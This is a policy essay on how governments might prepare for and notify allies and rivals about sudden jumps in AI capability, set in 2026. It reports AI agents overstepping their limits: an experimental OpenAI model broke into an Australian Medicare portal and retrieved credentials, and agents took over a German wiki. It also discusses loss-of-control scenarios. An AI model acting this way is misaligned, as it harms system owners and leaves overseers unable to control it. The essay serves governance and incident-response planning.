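President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Each of his three vice chairs leads a committee, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, leads the committee on reporting and response. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

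POLITICO obtained the Force's charter, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* summarizes it in Croatian. The Force is to develop measures to better prepare the government and the private sector to respond to threats to the American people. It covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with particular attention to biosecurity and the water supply. Its members come from across the government, including the National Security Agency and the health department. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy until March, are outside advisers.

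Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* reports that, under its charter, the Force will examine existing laws, steps Congress could take and the current arrangements for reporting breaches, and will develop response strategies for advanced AI threats. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the Force will consider whether to make AI companies tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards.

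The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day term that ends around 12 February 2027. Wiles can extend the term or move the Force's functions to another agency. At the meeting, the Force also commissioned a risk report from the President's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

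Of all the American bodies, the Force comes closest to having responsibility for a capability jump. Its mandate includes readiness and response, and extends beyond cyberattacks. Clayton's post also gives him access to intelligence on foreign developers. But the published accounts describe a policy review, without a severity scale, escalation rule or chain of command for an emergency. A jump could easily fall to all three committees at once. Michael's would receive the warning, Kupor's would consider the risk to the power grid, and Ferguson's would examine whether the company had broken the law. Clayton would presumably have to decide between them while also running the intelligence agencies.

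The planned warning system also doesn't explicitly cover large gains in capability. The White House wants Michael to develop ways for companies to give early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards.) A large gain in capability could fit only under "other issues", and a company might reasonably conclude that it didn't belong there. The White House could easily add "unexpected gains in capability" to the list.

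The Force's first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, was minor, but the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate problems being reported late or corrected inadequately. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement. Those agencies can act only where a company has broken an existing law, so for events the reporting laws don't cover, the warning depends mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the administration.

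The next widely reported meeting came seven weeks later, on 3 December, when members of the Force met six technology companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cryptography protects bank payments and state secrets, so this is an example of officials judging a potentially harmful AI capability before it has done any damage. With a published severity scale, the public would have known what level the assessment implied and what finding would have raised it.

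Seven weeks between meetings is normal for a policy review. If capability doubled every 12 days, as in the fast scenario discussed earlier, it would grow about seventeenfold in that time. The committees can meet more often or in private, but a response plan would also need an official on call who could act before the next meeting.

The Force also lost Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. He and Clayton were to lead the working group on the White House's agreement with AI companies. By late November he was leaving, and *Is This World War III, Fought In Code?* (Eastman, 2026) quotes a CBS News report that the White House had fired him. The administration chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him, and GovCIO's *White House CTO Outlines Federal AI Agenda* describes her as acting director. The change came while the FBI was investigating an apparent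 intrusion into its national crime database and the Agriculture Department was recovering from a breach. Emergency plans usually assign tasks to an office and name a deputy because officials can leave during a crisis.

Democrats have criticised the Force more broadly. Representative Lori Trahan said that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan's point seems more serious for emergency planning, because the Force may close in February and so cannot commit to responding to emergencies after that. Wiles could prevent this gap by handing its functions to a permanent agency.

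### Justice, the Pentagon and the companies

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November, under a memorandum of 13 October. According to the National Law Review, it has six functions:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI;
- keep investigations from getting in each other's way;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
- act as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force and other agencies;
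- absorb an AI task force from January 2026 and coordinate the department's own civil lawsuits on AI;
- write guidance on prosecution and companies' compliance, and advise on legislation.

The memorandum is mostly about misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. If a company's model became far more capable without anyone breaking the law, these prosecutors would have no case to bring. They could still be useful as the Force's single source of legal advice. But their coordinating role might cause delays, because under the memorandum prosecutors are asked to notify the task force, if it requests this, when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges.

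Pentagon planning explicitly covers much more capable AI systems. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, part of the annual defence act, requires a committee to study how adversaries might use advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, and to develop options for defence. That would cover a foreign developer taking a surprise lead, which the other American bodies largely neglect. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. That schedule is sensible for a study, and the statute does not put the committee in charge of emergency response.

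On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks it, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

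The meeting on 3 December set deadlines for most of this. By 31 December 2026 the companies should have formed the internal team, hired the auditor and announced a process for internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet. As of early December 2026, none of these deadlines had passed.

The first layer could matter a great deal in a jump, because under it companies watch for new capabilities during training, well before release. However, the four layers extend only from the engineers to the board, and none requires a company to tell the government what it has found. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement also provides no government-appointed auditor and no common test method, so two companies could measure the same ability and reach different conclusions. The signatories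 plan to meet regularly to develop shared standards. According to the text of the agreement, it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

| American plan or body | Use in a cyberattack | Use in a capability jump |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan | Full plan with levels and lead agencies | Little, until the jump leads to an attack |
| Coordination group of July 2026 | Shares vulnerabilities that AI systems find | Only for a jump in hacking ability |
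| Super Intelligence Force | Within its mandate | Within its mandate, but with no published plan |
| Justice Department task force | Prosecutes attackers | Only if someone breaks the law |
| Pentagon steering committee | Studies how adversaries might use AI | Studies advanced AI, including general AI, but does not run the response |
| White House Accord | Companies try to prevent their models from attacking | Companies monitor capability but need not tell the government |

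Companies also need internal plans. The federal practices of October recommend severity scoring and drills, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If every company invents its own scale, officials will have to ask what a developer means by "level 3". A common scale for companies and government would avoid this, and the signatories' meetings on standards would be a good place to start developing one.

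### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 includes AI security among the risks that officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. Chinese law sorts most natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades, from ordinary to especially serious, and uses blue, yellow, orange and red for warnings. Local and national officials would therefore handle an AI emergency through a system they already know, without having to invent a chain of command.

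The plan is general, and the detail has to come from elsewhere. In September 2025 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. The guide is for companies that run these services, so it suits failures in products people already use much better than it suits a model that a developer has not released.

China's emergency response system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the mechanisms for the first two are still under development for AI, and proposes borrowing them from the safety policies of frontier developers. Under such a policy, a company commits in advance to stricter safeguards if tests before deployment show that a model has crossed a threshold for dangerous capabilities. The tests would serve as the warning and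 the safeguards as prevention.

This comes closer to a plan for a capability jump than the American cyber scale does, because the trigger is what the model can do. But like other testing before deployment, it could miss a model in internal use. It also leaves the later phases much as they were. Someone would still have to decide which ministry leads when a model crosses a threshold but nobody has been hurt.

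### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain, the EU and Australia appear to have no published plan specifically for a jump in AI capability, but all three have crisis arrangements that could cover it. In Britain, each emergency has a lead government department, and ministers and officials meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms (COBR) when several departments are involved. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute, would be the natural lead for AI, though the institute's work is testing models and doing research, which differs from managing an emergency.

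The EU agreed a blueprint in 2025 for managing large cyber crises, and its AI Office receives reports of serious AI incidents. Member states remain responsible for national security, so officials in Brussels would have to pass a warning on to 27 governments before most possible responses could begin. Australia's crisis management framework names a lead minister and agency for each main kind of hazard. AI does not appear to have its own entry, so an AI emergency would probably go to whoever handles the nearest equivalent, most likely cybersecurity.

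In all three cases, the government could probably manage the consequences of a jump once they resembled a familiar disaster. It lacks a rule for the earlier period, when testers have found something alarming but no hospital, bank or power company has reported a problem. A short written agreement between the testers and the crisis centre, covering which findings justify a call and who answers it at night, would fill much of the gap.

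Any plan will depend on the few people who can examine an advanced model. The initial budgets of government AI institutes indicate their scale. Britain began with £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, and Australia announced A$29.9 million for its own in late 2025. These budgets have since changed. No government can recruit and security-clear a team of AI specialists within a two-week emergency, but it could keep a list of outside experts who already have clearances, much as armed forces keep reservists.

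### Proposals for something better

Proposals for AI emergency planning differ mainly in the event they prepare for. Wasil, Smith and colleagues' *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines whether the US government could detect, prevent and respond to three threats: a powerful system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. It draws on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where officials also prepare without knowing what will happen or when. This approach supports creating a dedicated emergency response unit, since the three threats require different specialists but all require action within hours.

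RAND, a research organisation that often works for governments, focused on the first of those scenarios in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (July 2025), which follows an incident from detection through escalation to containment. This narrow focus forces precise questions, such as what counts as loss of control and whom a company should call, but it excludes an obedient model with dangerous new abilities.

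In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, focused more on the capacities that government needs to build. These are less visible than a new unit and easier to cut, but they would be useful in any scenario. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, starts from the automation of AI research. Its proposal is the most direct preparation of the four for an intelligence explosion, because the government would be planning for the cause while it was still inside the companies. It would help least with a jump from a single training run.

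The proposals are compatible, and a government with limited money could reasonably start with three things that would support all of them: people who can assess a model quickly, a way for companies to contact those people, and an official with the authority to act on their findings. It is harder to say whether this requires a new organisation.

The usual objection to a central AI emergency body is that it would duplicate the cyber and disaster agencies, which already have round-the-clock operations centres, relationships with hospitals and power companies, and experience of real emergencies. A new body would need a year or more to acquire any of these. In the meantime it would compete for the same few experts, and companies would not know whom to call. By November 2026 an American company with a rogue agent could plausibly have contacted the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department,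 CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency or CAISSI. The Justice Department evidently saw a similar problem internally, since one of its task force's functions is to keep investigations from conflicting.

The argument for letting existing agencies lead is persuasive for the response to harm. If an AI system shuts down a water plant, the people who normally restore water plants should be in charge. The argument is much weaker for the days before any harm, when the main task is to judge what a model can do and how fast it is improving. Disaster agencies have little expertise in this, and cyber agencies would understand only the hacking part. If a jump affected hacking, biology and research at once, each agency could also end up handling its own share with nobody assessing the whole.

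A small permanent unit would probably be enough. It could sit inside an existing agency, receive the warnings, declare the severity level and assign each consequence to the agency that normally handles it. It would be harder to give the unit enough standing for the FBI or the Pentagon to accept its judgement in a crisis, and that depends more on who its head reports to than on the size of its staff. The Super Intelligence Force already has that standing, through Wiles and the President, but it is temporary. CAISSI is permanent and has more of the expertise, but it ranks low within the Commerce Department. Moving the Force's response functions to CAISSI in February, with a direct line to the White House, would combine the Force's standing with CAISSI's expertise and permanence without creating another agency.

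## Telling allies

Whoever takes charge of the response to a capability jump will soon have to decide which friendly governments to tell. The host state, the country where the developer is headquartered, would most likely be the United States. Its allies run the same software and use the same companies' models, but almost all the evidence would be in the United States.

### What a warning is for

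The most urgent reason to tell allies is defence. If a new model can find flaws in common software, a hospital in Melbourne needs the repair as much as one in Boston. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in on 24 July, eight days after the company disclosed it. The agency could do this because the attack was public. If a model had gained the same skills without attacking anyone, the agency would have had nothing to publish until someone in the United States told it about the model.

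A warning also helps governments avoid giving a company contradictory orders. American officials might tell a developer to delete every copy of a model held abroad, while British police order it to preserve the copy in a London data centre as evidence.

Finally, a warning prevents surprise. An ally that learns of a jump from a newspaper can't tell whether the host was slow to tell it or was keeping an advantage to itself. It may assume the latter and restrict the company's products or rush its own AI programme.

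### Telling early or telling late

The host has reasons to wait. Test results might be classified, or might reveal how its spies watch a foreign developer. The company would consider its methods trade secrets, and news of them could move share prices. Officials might also want to use the model for defence or intelligence before anyone else knows it exists.

Telling more allies makes a leak more likely. Suppose each government has a 2% chance of leaking the news within a week. Telling four partners then carries about an 8% chance of a leak (1 − 0.98⁴), and telling all 31 of America's NATO allies carries about a 47% chance (1 − 0.98³¹).

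| Choice | Gains | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell at the first alarm | Allies can repair software before the capability spreads, and may spot mistakes in the host's evidence | Most first alarms are false, leaks are likelier, and the host may lose some of its lead |
| Tell after confirmation | The message is more reliable, and the host keeps its secrets for longer | Allies lose days of preparation, may hear from the press and may trust the host less next time |

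The host could avoid many of these problems by telling allies in stages. It could call a few close partners after the first alarm, make clear that the alarm is unconfirmed, and tell the wider group after a second, independent check. Partners would hardly tire of these calls, since alarms in the earlier illustration came about once every four years.

### The Medicare breach

The clearest case of late notification so far is a small accident. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of it. In June 2026 the company was training and testing an experimental model it did not intend to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

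On 18 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up figures on Australia's public health insurance. Without an account or password, it ran commands on the server through the public page, read internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

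OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while searching billions of past agent runs for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. It spent a month checking the facts. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily sweep of the inbox, and began validating the flaw after the weekend. They confirmed it on 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

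About 93 days passed between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it. Nobody noticed the breach for the first 54 days. For the next 30, OpenAI knew about it but Australia did not. Officials then took nine days to pass the message up through the Australian government. A strict deadline for OpenAI would have removed most of the 30-day delay but would not have shortened the other two.

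The early accounts were also wrong or incomplete. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September. OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), but its 28 September statement said the model had retrieved some. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had said contacts with three other agencies looked normal. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health system.

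Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the choice of email address. Government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce it first.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted more facts before speaking, but had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

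By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents. A government that hears only about its own case cannot see a pattern across them, but the developer can, and so could a host government that collected the notices.

### Who owed Australia a warning

OpenAI's legal duty to report was unclear. Australia's privacy law requires organisations that hold personal data to give notice of serious breaches, and its infrastructure law requires the operator of a system under attack to report it. Neither is designed for an intruder reporting its own intrusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* notes that Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and a government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence. Such offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, and nobody had told the model to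 break in. The government's rapid review is examining what AI companies should have to report, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

The practical case for prompt notice was much stronger, because OpenAI knew about an open flaw in a government server for 30 days while the server's owner did not. A criminal could have found and used the flaw at any point in that time.

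European rules have a similar gap. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where researchers found about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. OpenAI had signed the EU code of practice, but the code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly.

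The US government's legal duty to Australia was weaker still. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states. That duty applies only if the state knows, and no American law clearly required OpenAI to tell the US government about the Medicare breach. The ANZUS treaty commits the United States and Australia to consult when either sees a threat to its security in the Pacific, and in 2011 the two governments agreed that this could include a cyberattack. A break-in at a statistics portal is far too minor to trigger that commitment.

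In a capability jump, more of the responsibility for telling allies would fall on the host government. There might be no victim for the company to notify, and the company might be unable to share classified test results. Only the host government could decide which allies should see them. A plan therefore needs one rule for companies that harm somebody abroad and another for governments that learn of a dangerous new capability.

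### The channels available

The United States could warn its allies through several existing channels. The speeds below are estimates based on how each one normally works.

| Channel | What it could carry | Likely speed | Who would be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | Classified test results, signs of attack and intelligence on foreign developers | Hours | Japan, South Korea and the whole EU |
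| NATO consultation | A political warning and a joint position, with little technical detail | A day or more | Australia, Japan and South Korea |
| G7, a group of seven large democracies, plus the EU | Agreement among leaders on what to ask of companies | A day or more | Australia and South Korea |
| Network of government AI institutes | Test methods and results | Days to weeks | Countries without an institute |
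| UK AI Security Institute's early access | Direct observation of an unreleased American model | Before release | Every ally except Britain |

Five Eyes is the best channel for a first call because its agencies already exchange secret material every day. A message sent through it would have gone directly to the Australian Signals Directorate instead of waiting five days in another agency. But the people who repair hospital networks rarely have clearance to read these messages, so the sender should attach an unclassified version.

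NATO can convene quickly. Under Article 4 of its treaty, any member may call for consultations when it believes its security is under threat, and in September 2025 the allies met on the same day Poland shot down Russian drones. But a secret would be hard to keep in a discussion among 32 governments, so NATO would be more useful for agreeing on a public position once the facts are fairly clear.

The G7's main AI reporting scheme is unsuitable for emergencies. Under the Hiroshima process, developers answer a questionnaire about their safety practices and the OECD publishes the answers. In its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes testing its models with the US and UK institutes. Such information helps an official judge a warning, but the scheme doesn't deliver warnings, so in an emergency the G7 leaders would have to telephone each other.

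The AI institutes have more of the necessary expertise. Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, thinks allied rapid-response teams would most likely be based in the institutes' network, because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Their governments would first have to give them a role in emergencies. Australia's institute, which waited nine days to hear about a breach in its own country, also needs to be better connected to the rest of its government.

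Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before release, and in December 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint tests of OpenAI's o1. Britain could therefore notice a dangerous gain in capability before any other ally, and conceivably before most of the American government. But the institute needs the companies' consent, and they could withhold an internal research model. Confidentiality terms may also prevent Britain from passing on what it finds. The United States should probably agree with Britain in advance on which findings the institute may share, and with whom.

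A company may also let an ally use a restricted model for defence. Libatique's *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release* reports that Australian agencies joined one such programme, Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Their inclusion was confirmed on 4 June, two weeks before the Medicare breach, but the programme gave Canberra no warning of what another company's model was doing.

### Two treaties that require a warning

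States have accepted a duty to warn each other of some other dangers. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. The International Health Regulations of 2005 followed the SARS epidemic of 2003, which China at first concealed.

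| Feature | Nuclear convention, 1986 | Health regulations, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident with an actual or likely release of radioactive material that could affect another state's safety | An event that may constitute a public health emergency of international concern |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state assesses the event |
| Recipient | States that are or may be physically affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | World Health Organization (WHO) |
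| Content | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, likely development, the release, the weather and protective measures | The event and any health measures, then test results, source, cases, deaths and conditions that affect its spread |
| If the state says nothing | No procedure for checking unofficial reports | The WHO may use other sources and ask the state, which must give a first reply within 24 hours |

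Several features of these treaties would work for AI with little change. Both require contact points that are available at all times, which would have solved the problem of the unread inbox. Both let a state send the information it has and add details later. The nuclear convention also lets the sender mark information as confidential, which would be very important for test results.

The health regulations include a particularly useful test for deciding which events require notification. Officials ask whether the event's impact is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must send a notification if at least two answers are yes. For AI, officials could ask whether the gain in a dangerous ability is large, whether it was unexpected, whether the model or method could spread abroad, and whether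 allies would need to act before the model's release. A model that suddenly automated most AI research inside one company would meet at least two of these criteria, though it would not count as an incident under any of the American state laws.

The 24-hour rule has a loophole: the 24 hours start only once the state has assessed the event. ITPro reports that OpenAI similarly attributed its month of silence to "validating and investigating the facts". An annex to the regulations partly closes the loophole by saying that states should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours. If both limits had applied to OpenAI, it would have had to warn Australia by 14 August.

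A model's new ability leaves no physical evidence for other countries to measure, which is hard to replace. The Soviet Union could not hide Chernobyl for long, because radiation crossed the border and any country could measure it. Laboratories abroad can identify a new virus in a traveller. Without such evidence, a government that stays silent has much less reason to fear exposure, and one that warns its allies has less proof to offer.

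A cryptographic hash would help a little. It is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The host could send allies the hash of its test records with the first warning and keep the records secret. If it later released the records, allies could check that nobody had altered them since the warning. They would still need results of their own to tell whether the tests had been run honestly.

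The nuclear convention directs the first warning to countries that may be physically affected, which in practice depends largely on the wind. A model's weights can reach any country with an internet connection, so the host would have to choose recipients by what they could do with the warning rather than by how close they are.

Neither treaty sets a penalty for silence, and countries that report can suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of covid to the WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. If a host reports a jump, allies might block its companies' products. They could reduce the host's fear of this by promising to consult it before imposing any restriction, except where they face an immediate attack.

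### Agreeing on the tools in advance

Allies may not agree on when a warning is due. In the RAND report on loss of control, Somani and colleagues found that governments have no common framework for analysing such events, and that developers' safety policies set no clear threshold for an emergency response. Two governments could therefore read the same test result and disagree about whether it indicated an emergency.

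Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis and keeping them ready. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which countries could conclude fairly quickly because an American-led draft had existed for years. A ready-made AI agreement would need a settled core, including its scope, main duties and wording. It should have separate parts, so that governments can use only those that fit the crisis, and it should rely on existing enforcement bodies. Governments would also agree on "red lines", such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons, that trigger particular steps when crossed.

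Chatham House accepts that governments may not use a prepared text, since that depends on political will at the time. This is a good reason to begin with a modest arrangement. Close allies could agree by letter, within a few months and without a treaty, to exchange telephone numbers, thresholds and a standard form. A wider treaty could follow, though it took the Chernobyl disaster to make governments agree in five months, which was exceptionally fast.

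### A first notification message

The form should be short enough to complete within an hour. The entries below describe a fictional jump in hacking ability.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Number, time and status | Notice 1, 14 March, 06:20 UTC. Real event, unconfirmed |
| Sender | Name and telephone number of the duty officer, available at all hours |
| Type of event | Capability jump. No known attack, theft of weights or loss of control |
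| What is known | In company tests, an unreleased model broke into 9 of 10 well-defended networks. The previous model broke into 1 |
| What is uncertain | Government testers have not yet repeated the result. Ability in biology unknown |
| Dates | Tests ended 12 March. The company told the government on 13 March |
| Developer and location | Name of the company and model. Weights in two data centres, one of them in the recipient's country |
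| Danger to the recipient | The model found flaws in two common email servers. Repair instructions attached |
| Steps taken | The developer has disconnected the model from the internet. Government testers arrive today |
| Requests | Repair the servers, preserve data-centre logs, and call before giving the developer any orders |
| Handling | For officials and network defenders only. No public statement before 15 March, 18:00 UTC, unless the news leaks |
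| Evidence | Hash of the test records |
| Next update | 14 March, 18:20 UTC, even if nothing has changed |

Senders should be free to write "unknown" in most of these fields, or they will delay the notice until they can fill them in. Later notices should list corrections first, because a recipient who has already acted on a mistake, such as a false assurance about stolen passwords, needs to know quickly. The duty officer should also telephone the recipient, and treat the notice as undelivered until someone there has read back the notice number.

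## Telling rivals and the United States–China incident channel

A warning written for an ally would contain details the United States would not want China to have, such as the model's test scores and the location of its weights. American officials might still need to send China some kind of warning, because the two countries have the most advanced AI developers and each government worries that the other will use AI against it.

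### Why warn a rival

The simplest reason to contact a rival government is to explain an attack that nobody ordered. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company, investigators there would have found an American company's model working faster than any human team. They could easily have concluded that the US government was behind it. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

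A denial alone would be weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The United States would be more convincing if it shared information that an attacker would keep secret, such as the accounts and network addresses the agents were using and the flaws they had exploited. China could check much of this against its own logs and use it to remove any remaining agents.

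The message should also arrive before China finds the intrusion, since an explanation afterwards looks like an excuse. That may be impossible if the company is slow to discover the intrusion. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack and 54 days to notice the Medicare breach.

A warning could also reduce a rival's fear of falling permanently behind. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Chinese leaders may well feel the same about an American victory. If they learned from a leak that an American company had automated its research, they would have to guess how far the company had got and what the Pentagon planned to do with the results. A quick message could tell them that the model was offline and not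 in military use, if that was true.

### Why a state might say nothing

Warning a rival reveals a lead. The rival learns even from a vague warning that a particular feat is possible, so it no longer has to wonder whether to try. It might then put more money into its own programme, try to steal the model's weights, or sabotage the project. It might also suspect that the warning is a bluff.

Some opponents of AI agreements worry more about where talks could lead. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns that talks could drift towards enforceable limits on American companies, which would let other countries catch up. President Trump has a similar concern. He agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay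 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Secrecy is much easier to justify for a capability jump than for an intrusion. The victim of an intrusion may discover it anyway, and a warning need not reveal much about the model. A jump inside a company might stay secret for months. So it would make sense for a government to tell a rival about an intrusion at once, even if the evidence is incomplete, but to wait for an independent check before telling it about a jump.

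### The sabotage argument

The best-known theory of how rivals would react to a jump is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that rivals would sabotage a state's project to build vastly superhuman AI before it succeeded, because a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone.

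States that fear a rival's bid for AI dominance could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the rival's data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should be willing to make an all-out bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the situation fairly well, and that governments could make it more stable by clarifying what would provoke each kind of sabotage and by building data centres away from cities.

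Critics doubt that deterrence would work this way. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how little rivals can see of each other's progress. A missile launch is obvious, but a sudden improvement in algorithms may leave no trace outside the company that made it. Spies could miss a real bid for dominance or mistake an ordinary product for one.

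Sabotage might also achieve little. Developers can keep copies of the weights in several places, and bombing a data centre does not destroy what the researchers have learned. States have not agreed on where a commercial project becomes a bid for dominance, so one could cross a rival's line without knowing it. Because both countries have nuclear weapons, a threat to bomb data centres may not be believable. Supporters can reply that covert sabotage might only need to delay a project by a few months for the rival to catch up.

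A simple calculation shows how a warning could affect a rival's decision whether to attempt sabotage. Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that a jump will lead to its domination, *L* the loss it would then suffer, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and *C* the harm it would expect from attempting sabotage, including the risk of war. Sabotage is worthwhile for the rival if *s* × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If, for illustration, *L* is 100, *C* is 10 and *s* is 0.5, the rival would attempt sabotage if it put the chance of domination above 20%.

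If the rival's estimate started at 10%, a message that only announced a breakthrough might raise it to 40% and provoke an attack. The same message with good evidence that the model was offline might raise it to just 15%. A leak could be worse than either message, because the rival would take the concealment as a sign of hostile plans. So a warning is safest when it includes evidence of restraint, and it is most useful when the rival would probably have found out anyway.

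If the critics are right that sabotage rarely works, warning a rival is also less dangerous. With *s* at 0.1, the threshold rises from 20% to 100%, and sabotage at a cost of 10 is never worthwhile. But if covert tampering has a cost of only 1, the threshold falls to 10%. A state that warned a rival would therefore need to protect the project especially against low-cost, deniable sabotage. It could start by leaving the project's location and technical details out of the message.

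### How the channel came about

The United States and China had last held official AI talks in May 2024, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to start a new dialogue. Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The proposal excluded export controls on chips, a subject that could easily have stalled the talks.

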